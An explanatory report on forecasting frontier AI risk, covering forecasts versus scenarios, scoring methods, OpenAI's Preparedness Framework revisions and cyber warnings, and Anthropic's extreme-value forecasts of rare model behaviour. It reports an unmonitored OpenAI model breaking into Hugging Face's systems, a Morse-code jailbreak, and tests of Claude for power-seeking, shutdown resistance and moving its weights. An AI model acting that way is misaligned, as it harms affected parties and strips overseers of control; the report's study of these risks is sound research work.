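# Forecasting the risks of frontier AI models from data, and how such forecasts compare with scenarios

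## What a forecast of AI risk is, and how it differs from a scenario

Forecasting the risks of frontier AI means estimating what dangerous things the next AI models will be able to do, how people will misuse them, and how much harm will follow. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers need these estimates to decide what safeguards a model should have, and governments need them to decide what to prepare for. Both face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma", because models improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government may entrench measures that don't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed if it waits for conclusive data.

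Forecasts and scenarios can both guide action before the evidence is complete. A scenario is a connected story of how events could unfold. In December 2023, OpenAI said it wanted to move beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions.

### From capability to harm

A model's ability to write malicious code does not cause harm by itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a causal chain from capability to harm: someone develops a system with the capability, the system becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harmful event occurs, and further damage follows. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws contributes to closing a hospital only if someone with access to it intends an attack, the attack gets past the hospital's defences, and the staff fail to restore their systems in time.

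The model must also provide uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures harmful uplift against the documents, search engines and ordinary software that a determined user already has. An expert criminal may gain little from a model that greatly helps a novice, so the same test score can correspond to very different amounts of uplift for different users.

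Accidents can happen without a malicious user, so a forecast of them considers the model's propensity instead of a user's intent. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way, as distinct from its capability to do so. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, treats both capability and propensity as necessary for judging how likely a harm is, and describes the science of measuring either one as at an early stage.

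Most of the data are about the first step in the chain, what a model can do or tends to do. They come from tests called evaluations, and often from benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of such tests. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that public attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at measuring capabilities, which it calls "sources of risks, not risks themselves". There are fewer data on the later steps. An uplift experiment needs human participants, some with the model and some without, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* found that the few existing studies had too few participants, lacked control conditions, or used methods too different to compare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the data on what happens after release as a patchwork of usage figures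 that companies choose to disclose and incident databases that rely on voluntary reports.

Even the capability data can understate or overstate what a model can do. A test may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than a real user would. The effort testers put into getting a model's best performance is called elicitation, and too little of it makes a model look safer than it is. The Singapore agenda cites a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. Test scores can also make a model look more capable than it is. Bengio and colleagues point out that a score of 90% on a programming benchmark does not show that a model can build working software.

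The steps also take time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, separates the date when a capability first exists from the dates when it enters widely used products and when it measurably affects society. Productivity gains in American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Two forecasters who seem to disagree by fifteen years may be predicting different steps.

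### Forecast, scenario and risk model

In this report, a forecast gives a probability or a range for something that observers can later check, so it needs a date and a rule for settling the answer. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened.

Climate science has long distinguished scenarios from forecasts. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, calls a scenario a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached. The British government's GO-Science uses the word in the same way. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) offers five futures for testing policies and adds, "They are not predictions". Other writers are less strict about the distinction. AI 2027 tells a detailed story of the coming years, which its writers meant to be as accurate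 a prediction as they could manage.

A risk model combines scenarios with forecasts. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios that run from the source of danger to the harm, and then estimating how likely and severe each one is.

AI-assisted hacking illustrates the difference between a forecast and a scenario. Ziosi and colleagues describe a scenario in which criminal groups with moderate resources attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In it, an AI model gathers staff email addresses, writes the ransomware, and composes convincing phishing messages that trick staff into opening it.

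A forecaster would turn this worry into a specific question, such as whether insurers in a given country will pay at least twice as much in ransomware claims from small firms in 2028 as in 2026. She might put the probability at 25%, and early in 2029 everyone could check the outcome. But the probability alone would be little help to a minister deciding what to do.

A scenario writer would follow one gang. It rents a cheap model, and uses the money from its first victims to fund more attacks. Insurers raise their prices, and many firms drop their cover. Then the gang attacks a company that runs payroll for thousands of others, whose employees miss a payday. Nobody has said how likely this is, but an official who reads it may well ask which payroll companies the country depends on.

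A risk modeller would put numbers on the steps. The figures here are invented:

expected yearly loss = attempted attacks × chance of success × loss per success

- Without AI: 10,000 × 2% × 150,000 dollars = 30 million dollars
- With AI: 20,000 × 3% × 150,000 dollars = 90 million dollars

The model's contribution is the difference, 60 million dollars a year. The exact success rate is unknown, and if it could be anywhere from 2% to 6%, the loss with AI ranges from 60 to 180 million. When several inputs are uncertain, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the loss, repeats this thousands of times and reports the spread. The calculation also assumes that all attempts are alike. Touzet and colleagues note that attackers learn from their failures, so treating attempts as independent will understate the chance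 that one eventually succeeds.

### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters have four main sources, and often mix them. The simplest is extrapolation, extending a pattern in past data to times or conditions not yet observed. Many quantities in AI have grown exponentially, and for those the formula is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

where x₀ is the value today, t is the time that has passed, and d is the doubling time, in the same units as t. A quantity that stands at 10 and doubles every six months will reach 10 · 2^(24/6) = 160 in two years. If the true doubling time is eight months it will reach only 80, and if it is four months, 640. An error of two months in d is easy to make with few data points, and here it changes the answer by a factor of two or four.

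The formula can also be solved for the doubling time: d = t / log₂(x(t)/x₀). Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute, the computation used to make a frontier model, has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which means it has doubled about every 4.6 to 6 months.

Extrapolation assumes that past trends will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It also fails with percentage scores, which cannot exceed 100%. On MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic knowledge, the best scores roughly doubled from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, and they cannot double again. As models near the maximum score, they reach saturation, the point at which they solve so much of a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them.

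A statistical model can allow for such a ceiling, for instance by fitting an S-shaped curve, and it can relate the outcome to measured causes as well as to time. The best-known examples are scaling laws, which link a model's performance to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Bengio and colleagues report that this relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They add that it is an empirical regularity that may break down outside the observed range, and that it predicts technical measures of performance rather than usefulness. Harm is presumably even further removed from those measures. Models that rely more on theory have more assumptions that could be wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that modest changes to one biological assumption can shift estimates of when AI will match the human brain by decades.

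Where data are missing, forecasters can ask people. Surveys draw on experts in the technology, while forecasting platforms and prediction markets combine the answers of large crowds and reward accuracy. Some studies recruit superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have proved accurate. The results of all these methods depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outdo humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The difference in meaning alone can hardly explain this 69-year gap.

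The newest source of forecasts is AI models themselves. The simplest method is to give a model a question and record the probability it returns. Stronger systems add steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes the leading entry on the institute's benchmark of forecasting skill, a system from the company Cassi AI. It splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, discards what is old or irrelevant, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning and produce the final number.

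### How to tell whether a forecast is any good

A forecast should include a range, such as a 95% confidence interval, which is produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The width of the range matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that AI training becomes about three times more efficient each year, but the underlying studies are consistent with anything from two to six times. Over four years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to a factor of 81, a twofold gain to 16, and a sixfold gain to 1,296. Such an interval reflects only the scatter in past data, not the chance that the trend will change.

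Probabilistic forecasts should, at a minimum, be calibrated. For example, about 70% of the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because someone who knows that 30% of questions on a platform resolve "yes" can be perfectly calibrated by answering 30% every time, without any insight into individual questions.

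The Brier score rewards both. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

BS = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Take two imaginary forecasters and three questions:

| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
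|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model passes a set hacking test by June | Yes (1) | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| An AI-run attack cuts power to a city by December | No (0) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Ransomware payments rise this year | No (0) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.163** | | **0.272** |

Ben came closer on two of the three questions but scored worse overall than if he had answered 50% to each, because a confident mistake worsens the score a lot. Three questions are too few to judge either forecaster.

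A forecaster's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave AI models questions from a prediction market with no news or other context. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. This is only modestly better than the score of about 0.216 from giving every question the same probability, the overall share of "yes" outcomes. Systems that can search do much better. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that the platform's top human forecasters were still ahead of AI in comparisons up to May 2026. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters, although it had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and had to extrapolate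 their performance.

The Brier score is a weak test of forecasts about catastrophes because it barely separates forecasters who call a rare event unlikely from those who call it impossible. If one event in a hundred happens, a forecaster who always says 1% will average a score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% will average 0.0100. It would take a very long record to tell them apart.

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so forecasters also back-test their methods. They hold out part of the past data, fit the method to the rest, and check how well it predicts the held-out part. For example, they might fit a curve to scores up to 2024 and compare its forecast for 2025 with the real scores. Leakage can spoil a back-test by letting information about the outcome into the forecast. An analyst who already knows the 2025 scores may pick a curve that fits them. An AI model may have been trained on data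 that includes the answer, and the Metaculus synthesis warns that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the answer does not work.

### The case for data and the case for scenarios

People who favour data argue first that a forecast can be checked against what happens. A forecaster who gives numbers and dates builds up a record, which can improve later forecasts. If events that she rates at 90% happen only 75% of the time, an analyst can adjust her future numbers accordingly. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers let officials compare risks and find the step in an attack where AI adds most to the danger. A scenario with no probability attached can't be checked in this way. Its detail may also mislead, since each added event makes the story more vivid but less likely. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have about an 11% chance of all happening.

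Those who favour scenarios reply that some of the gravest dangers have no relevant historical data. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of humans losing control of an AI system. Sarma and colleagues think that stories may be especially useful for reasoning about breaks from a trend, and they compare AI with military planning, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes four futures for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four plausible, and a policy that works in each of them can be chosen without knowing which will happen. Data are also biased, because what analysts quantify depends more on what they can measure than on which risks matter most, as Touzet and colleagues observe.

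Much of the disagreement is about how much warning there will be of a new danger. If test scores for a capability rise for a year before anyone can do harm with it, forecasters can extrapolate the trend. They will have no trend to extrapolate if the capability appears between one test and the next, or in a form that no existing test measures.

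## OpenAI's 2023 promise to forecast catastrophic risk

OpenAI promised data-driven predictions on 6 December 2023, when Aleksander Mądry, who led its new Preparedness team, addressed the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings in Washington between American senators and people who build or study AI. In the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he said that the company wanted its work on catastrophic risk to be "driven by facts and science", and so was investing in evaluations and forecasting. The forecasts were meant to show how a risk would develop, so that OpenAI could build safeguards before it needed them.

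Twelve days later, OpenAI published the rules for putting this into practice in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The company defined catastrophic risk as the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or of death or severe harm to many people.

### What OpenAI committed itself to

The Preparedness team would track four categories of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or do AI research without help. A model would get a risk level of low, medium, high or critical in each category. In cybersecurity, a medium-risk model might halve the time a skilled operator needs for key parts of an attack. A high-risk model can develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. A critical-risk model can find and exploit unknown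 flaws in all software, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

High and critical were capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI would not release a model at the high level until safeguards had reduced the risk to medium, and would not further develop a model at the critical level until safeguards had reduced the risk to high. Both rules also applied when OpenAI forecast that a model would reach the level, in which case the safeguards had to be ready by the time it did.

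A forecast could therefore delay a product. OpenAI planned to base its forecasts mainly on tests of its models before, during and after training, repeated whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The team would include versions that it had trained further for the misuse in question. Effective compute is the computation spent on training, adjusted for better methods, so a method that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute.

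Suppose a new model will use 16 times the effective compute of the last one, and the whole increase comes from raw computation at a steady pace. Tests at each doubling then fall at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the old figure, or after an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the training run. This gives a forecaster four points for a curve, but the last two are half the run apart. However, OpenAI promised to test more often if necessary to catch a change.

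The team would also do sustained research on scaling trends for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, and watch for real misuse. It would send a monthly report, including any changes in risk that it forecast, to the company's leadership, its board and an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI acknowledged that it had little evidence and called its own estimates of the levels speculative.

### An imagined forecast

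The document closes with two examples of the procedure. In the second, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way to prompt models. It updates its scaling estimates and projects that cyber risk will reach the critical level within six months, once a new model finishes training. The Safety Advisory Group fast-tracks the warning, and both the group and the chief executive accept the evidence. The company stops work on the model until safeguards can keep the risk at high or below, and it tightens security against anyone who would now want to steal the model. The team continues to test every month, with and without the safeguards, and an outside auditor confirms the results.

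Some invented numbers show how a prompt can change a forecast. Say the team regards a score of 80% on a hacking test as the sign of critical capability. Today's model scores 40%, scores have risen by 10 points with each doubling of effective compute, and the next model will have two more doublings behind it:

- With the old prompts: 40 + 2 × 10 = 60%
- With the new prompts, worth 20 points: 60 + 2 × 10 = 80%

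The next model, which looked safe by a wide margin, now looks critical, though nothing about its training has changed. The result is also sensitive to the estimated gain per doubling. If the true gain is 7 points, the score will be 74%, and OpenAI will have stopped work too early.

OpenAI's example gives a date, six months away, but no probability, no range, and no test result that would settle whether the team was right. It is a hypothetical scenario, although Mądry had said less than two weeks earlier that OpenAI wanted to get beyond those. OpenAI wanted to demonstrate a chain of decisions, and an invented case does that well. But the document contains no real forecast either, and its sample scorecard has the letters X and Y where the test results would go.

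### What remained of forecasting

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, removed the low and medium levels. OpenAI said they had played no part in running the process. They could still have helped with forecasting, because outsiders get a crude trend when a company reports that its models have gone from low to medium. With only high and critical left, outsiders have to piece together a trend from individual test scores.

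OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracked closely. It now tracked a capability this way only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society at large. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement stayed on the main list. Nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to a second list of "research categories", for which OpenAI promised to develop better tests.

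The second version dropped most of the forecasting provisions, including tests at every doubling of effective compute, research on scaling trends and a monthly report. OpenAI tied most testing to releases instead. The compute rule may have stopped making sense, because a model could become more dangerous with no large rise in compute. In the accompanying post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning let it improve models "sometimes without major new training runs".

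Only a few conditional clauses remained. OpenAI would start on safeguards when a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold". It would test a model partway through development if its forecasts justified this, and it would treat models with extreme caution if it forecast that they would reach the critical level. OpenAI no longer said who would make these forecasts, by what method, or how often.

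OpenAI also reworded the thresholds, so anyone who had predicted in 2023 when a model would reach the critical level for hacking would now have to say which wording they meant. In 2023, a model could reach that level by exploiting unknown flaws in all software projects. From 2025, "many hardened real-world critical systems" were enough. The threshold for self-improvement did become more exact. It is critical if, for several months on end, a model makes a generation's progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI could check this against its own records, but only after it had happened, so it added a second sign that might appear earlier, a research agent better than any human scientist.

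In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It covers persuasion again, now called harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also covers smaller disasters than the 2025 framework does. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while the 2025 threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

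OpenAI says it now estimates the probability and severity of harm for every category except manipulation. It did not publish these estimates in the document, or a date by which it expects a future model to reach a higher tier. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

### The warnings and how early they came

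OpenAI did warn the public before it placed its models at the new levels, though never very long before.

| Threshold | Public warning | Classification | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | June 2025 | July 2025 (ChatGPT Agent) | About a month |
| High, cybersecurity | 10 December 2025 | Early 2026 | A few months at most |
| Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 (Astra) | 25 days |

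Both warnings about the high level proved right. OpenAI had also given an earlier, vaguer warning about biology in April 2025, when it wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. But a company about to release a model knows more about it than anyone else. When OpenAI warned about biology in June, it had presumably already tested some form of the system it released in July, so the warning may have been closer to an early test report than to a forecast.

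The cybersecurity warning came with scores from a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory", and said it was planning as though each new one could reach the high level.

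Another gain of 49 points would take the score past 100%, so a forecaster would fit an S-shaped curve, which works with odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

- August: 27/73 ≈ 0.37
- November: 76/24 ≈ 3.17, or 8.6 times the August odds
- February, at the same rate: 3.17 × 8.6 ≈ 27, which is a score of about 96%

OpenAI could have published a forecast like this with a range, which would have had to be wide because there were only two results, from two different models. Even a correct forecast of 96% would not have shown whether the model had reached high capability. OpenAI defines high capability in words, such as removing the bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, and a nearly perfect score would mostly be a sign that the test was saturated. OpenAI concedes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

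The warning about the critical level came from tests of a model that already existed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had spent the previous few days testing Astra, an upcoming model, and had concluded the night before publication that it could not rule out critical capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the critical threshold. Two days later, the company released Astra with stronger protections, described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This was the event in the 2023 example, except that the imaginary team had foreseen it six months ahead.

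A longer warning would have been useful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, as of 18 August, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training through rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were stopped until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. In 2023, OpenAI had said it wanted forecasts because better security takes time to put in place.

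Part of the disruption came from a breach during testing, when a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model at the time. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, a choice that relied on an unstated and incorrect forecast of what its other models could do. The company has since extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models above a certain capability. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

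OpenAI gave no probability or range of dates with the warnings of December 2025 and August 2026, and its frameworks of 2023, 2025 and 2026 contain none for future models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does have a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment, using the company's internal traffic on its coding agent, Codex. Such a forecast covers the propensities of a model that OpenAI has already built, not when a later model will become able to do something dangerous.

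Outsiders can check one prediction, which OpenAI made about its own safety framework. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework.

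### Whether to wait for measurements

The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe for governments also applies to companies. If a company adds safeguards early, they may prove unnecessary, and a two-week pause in training is expensive. But if it waits for proof of the risk, the break-in may happen before the safeguards are in place.

Critics worry that putting measurement first encourages regulators to wait. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), argue that if regulators can act only on very strong evidence, they will systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They think the first rules should produce evidence by making the risks easier to identify and study.

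OpenAI's revisions lend this some support. Since April 2025, OpenAI has left dangers it cannot measure off its main list. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* to the removal of persuasion in particular. In 2023 OpenAI had defined the critical level of persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and Mowshowitz doubted that society could cope with such a model even with advance notice. He argued that a company has to track risks long before they become problems, and that this is the whole point of a preparedness framework.

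Measurability can hardly be the whole explanation, though, because some kinds of persuasion are fairly easy to measure. The sample scorecard from 2023 includes tests of whether a model's writing raises donations to a charity and whether its phishing emails get employees to hand over their login details.

Defenders of measurement reply that nobody can enforce a threshold without a way of telling when a model has crossed it. If a company promises to stop at "dangerous autonomy" but names no test, it can always decide that its latest model hasn't reached that point. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman similarly complains that OpenAI generally didn't specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked, so he thought the document was not much of a commitment. OpenAI did still address risks it could not yet measure. For example, it kept long-range autonomy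 as a research category and attached a duty to it: if a model is at the high level in any tracked area, the company must report on its safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

OpenAI's handling of Astra partly satisfies both sides. It tightened security because it could not rule out a critical capability, more than three weeks before it was sure. This shifts the burden of proof, but it works only where a poor test score would be reassuring. OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it thinks monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand. The first evidence would then come from people already using the model.

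## Anthropic's forecasts of rare behaviour from small samples

A developer may test a new model on a few thousand queries, while users may send it billions a day. A behaviour too rare to appear in the test can appear many times after release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to forecast such behaviours from small tests. This requires less extrapolation than forecasting a model that nobody has built yet, because the developer can already query the model and only needs to predict what it will do over more queries.

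### Why counting failures is not enough

Suppose a developer sends 900 queries and gets no harmful replies. If the true failure rate were 1 in 300, this would still happen about 5% of the time:

(1 − 1/300)^900 ≈ 0.05

The test result is therefore consistent with any failure rate up to about 1 in 300, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, 90,000 queries would produce about 300 failures, but the real number could also be zero. In general, N trials without a failure put the upper limit at about 3/N, so the developer would need about 270,000 replies without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 in 90,000.

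Counting harmful replies also discards information. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that got a harmless reply might get a harmful one on another attempt. One query may have a 1 in 50 chance of a harmful reply and another a 1 in a billion chance, but a test that samples one reply to each will probably record both as safe.

### How the method works

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate the probability p that the model's reply to each test query shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query and counting the bad ones. If the behaviour is a reply with one exact wording, they can also calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which takes much less compute and works even when p is tiny.

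They then convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with the probability but has no upper limit, so a straight line drawn through the scores never implies a probability above 1, however far it extends.

Next, they rank the queries and keep only the ten highest scores. Out of 900 queries, the highest score marks the level that about one query in 900 reaches, and the tenth highest the level that about one in 90 reaches. They fit a straight line through these ten points:

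log(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b

Here ψ(n) is the score that one query in n reaches, and a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To make the forecast, they put in a larger n, solve for the score and turn it back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies log p by the same fraction. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 900 queries and the last two are forecasts. For simplicity, the line goes through two points instead of ten.

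| One query in … | has at least this chance of a bad reply | −log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 900 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 9,000 (forecast) | 1 in 178 | 2.25 |
| 90,000 (forecast) | 1 in 49 | 1.69 |

The values in the last column fall by a quarter each time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this kind of extrapolation to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold it is further down.

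The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the most dangerous of the 900 had a 1 in 2,000 chance instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 90,000 queries would be 1 in 177 instead of 1 in 49. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues still found that their forecasts varied with which queries were in the test.

### Why the extremes should fall on a line

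The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values, once suitably rescaled, has a distribution that approaches one of three shapes, whichever distribution the values came from.

One of these shapes is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value x is

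S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small,

log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β

This is a straight line, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The individual scores don't have to follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as the distribution of their maximum tends towards a Gumbel.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three shapes will apply. With either shape other than the Gumbel, the line would bend, and a long extrapolation would come out much too low or too high. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel shape by analogy with scaling laws, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls in a straight line as the logarithm of training compute rises. They reason that taking the worst of more and more queries is a bit like training for longer. This analogy is only suggestive,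 so the case for a straight line depends mostly on how accurate its predictions are.

### What the forecasts measure

The simplest forecast is of the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. For misuse, this is roughly how well the most effective attack will work. In the example, it is 1 in 49 for 90,000 queries.

A developer might instead want to know how many queries are seriously dangerous. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability of getting a bad reply exceeds a chosen threshold. To find it, a forecaster starts from the threshold and uses the line to find the matching share of queries. With the invented numbers, about one query in 6 million has more than a 10% chance of getting a bad reply.

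The aggregate risk is the total: the probability of at least one bad reply when each of the n queries gets one reply.

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one bad reply can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 90,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the overall probability would be about 59%. Real queries differ in risk, so Jones and colleagues simulate the total, drawing ordinary queries from the test results and rare ones from the fitted line.

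### Results for misuse

Jones and colleagues picked 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents, and had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries on each. They calculated how likely four models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They split the queries into small test sets and much larger sets that stood in for deployment, so they could check every forecast.

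When Anthropic used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes it tried, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% were that close.

They compared this with a simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mainly on ordinary queries. The table converts each method's average error into a factor, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

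| Forecast | Line through the extremes | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 230 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test queries) | 19 | 330 |

The baseline's forecasts were least accurate for frequency because a small error in the height of the curve's tail causes a very large error in the estimated number of queries beyond a threshold.

The typical error was a factor of 47 even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny. But a developer whose model gets billions of queries needs to know whether the chance of a behaviour is one in a million or one in a billion.

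The errors did at least lean towards caution. The line gave too low a risk in 34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of dangerous help, because a model could convey the same fact in many other ways, and a single fact may provide little uplift. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies to each query and checking them for relevant information. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for simply assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. A developer would most want warning of cases where the highest probability was below 50% in the test but rose above it in the larger set, and the method predicted 75% of these rises. The larger sets contained at most 10,000 queries, because sampling so many replies takes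 a lot of compute.

The forecasts can also help with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. With a fixed budget, testers can have a cheaper model write many attacks or a better model write fewer. Choosing between these options based on the forecasts was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often the better one. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, the forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time.

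### Results for power-seeking

A model can also misbehave without an attacker. Companies adapt models with system prompts, standing instructions such as to act as a sales assistant or a medical adviser, and some of these prompts could unintentionally cause bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with them on 107 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse the agency's existing policies or create new ones. Creating new ones counts as power-seeking. Other questions tested whether the model would resist a shutdown or move its weights (the numbers that make up the model) elsewhere.

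The line's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Its advantage was smaller on the questions where a developer would most need a forecast, those where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. The errors there were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well. The line was far better at forecasting how many system prompts would lead to a bad answer. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with about 12,500 for the baseline.

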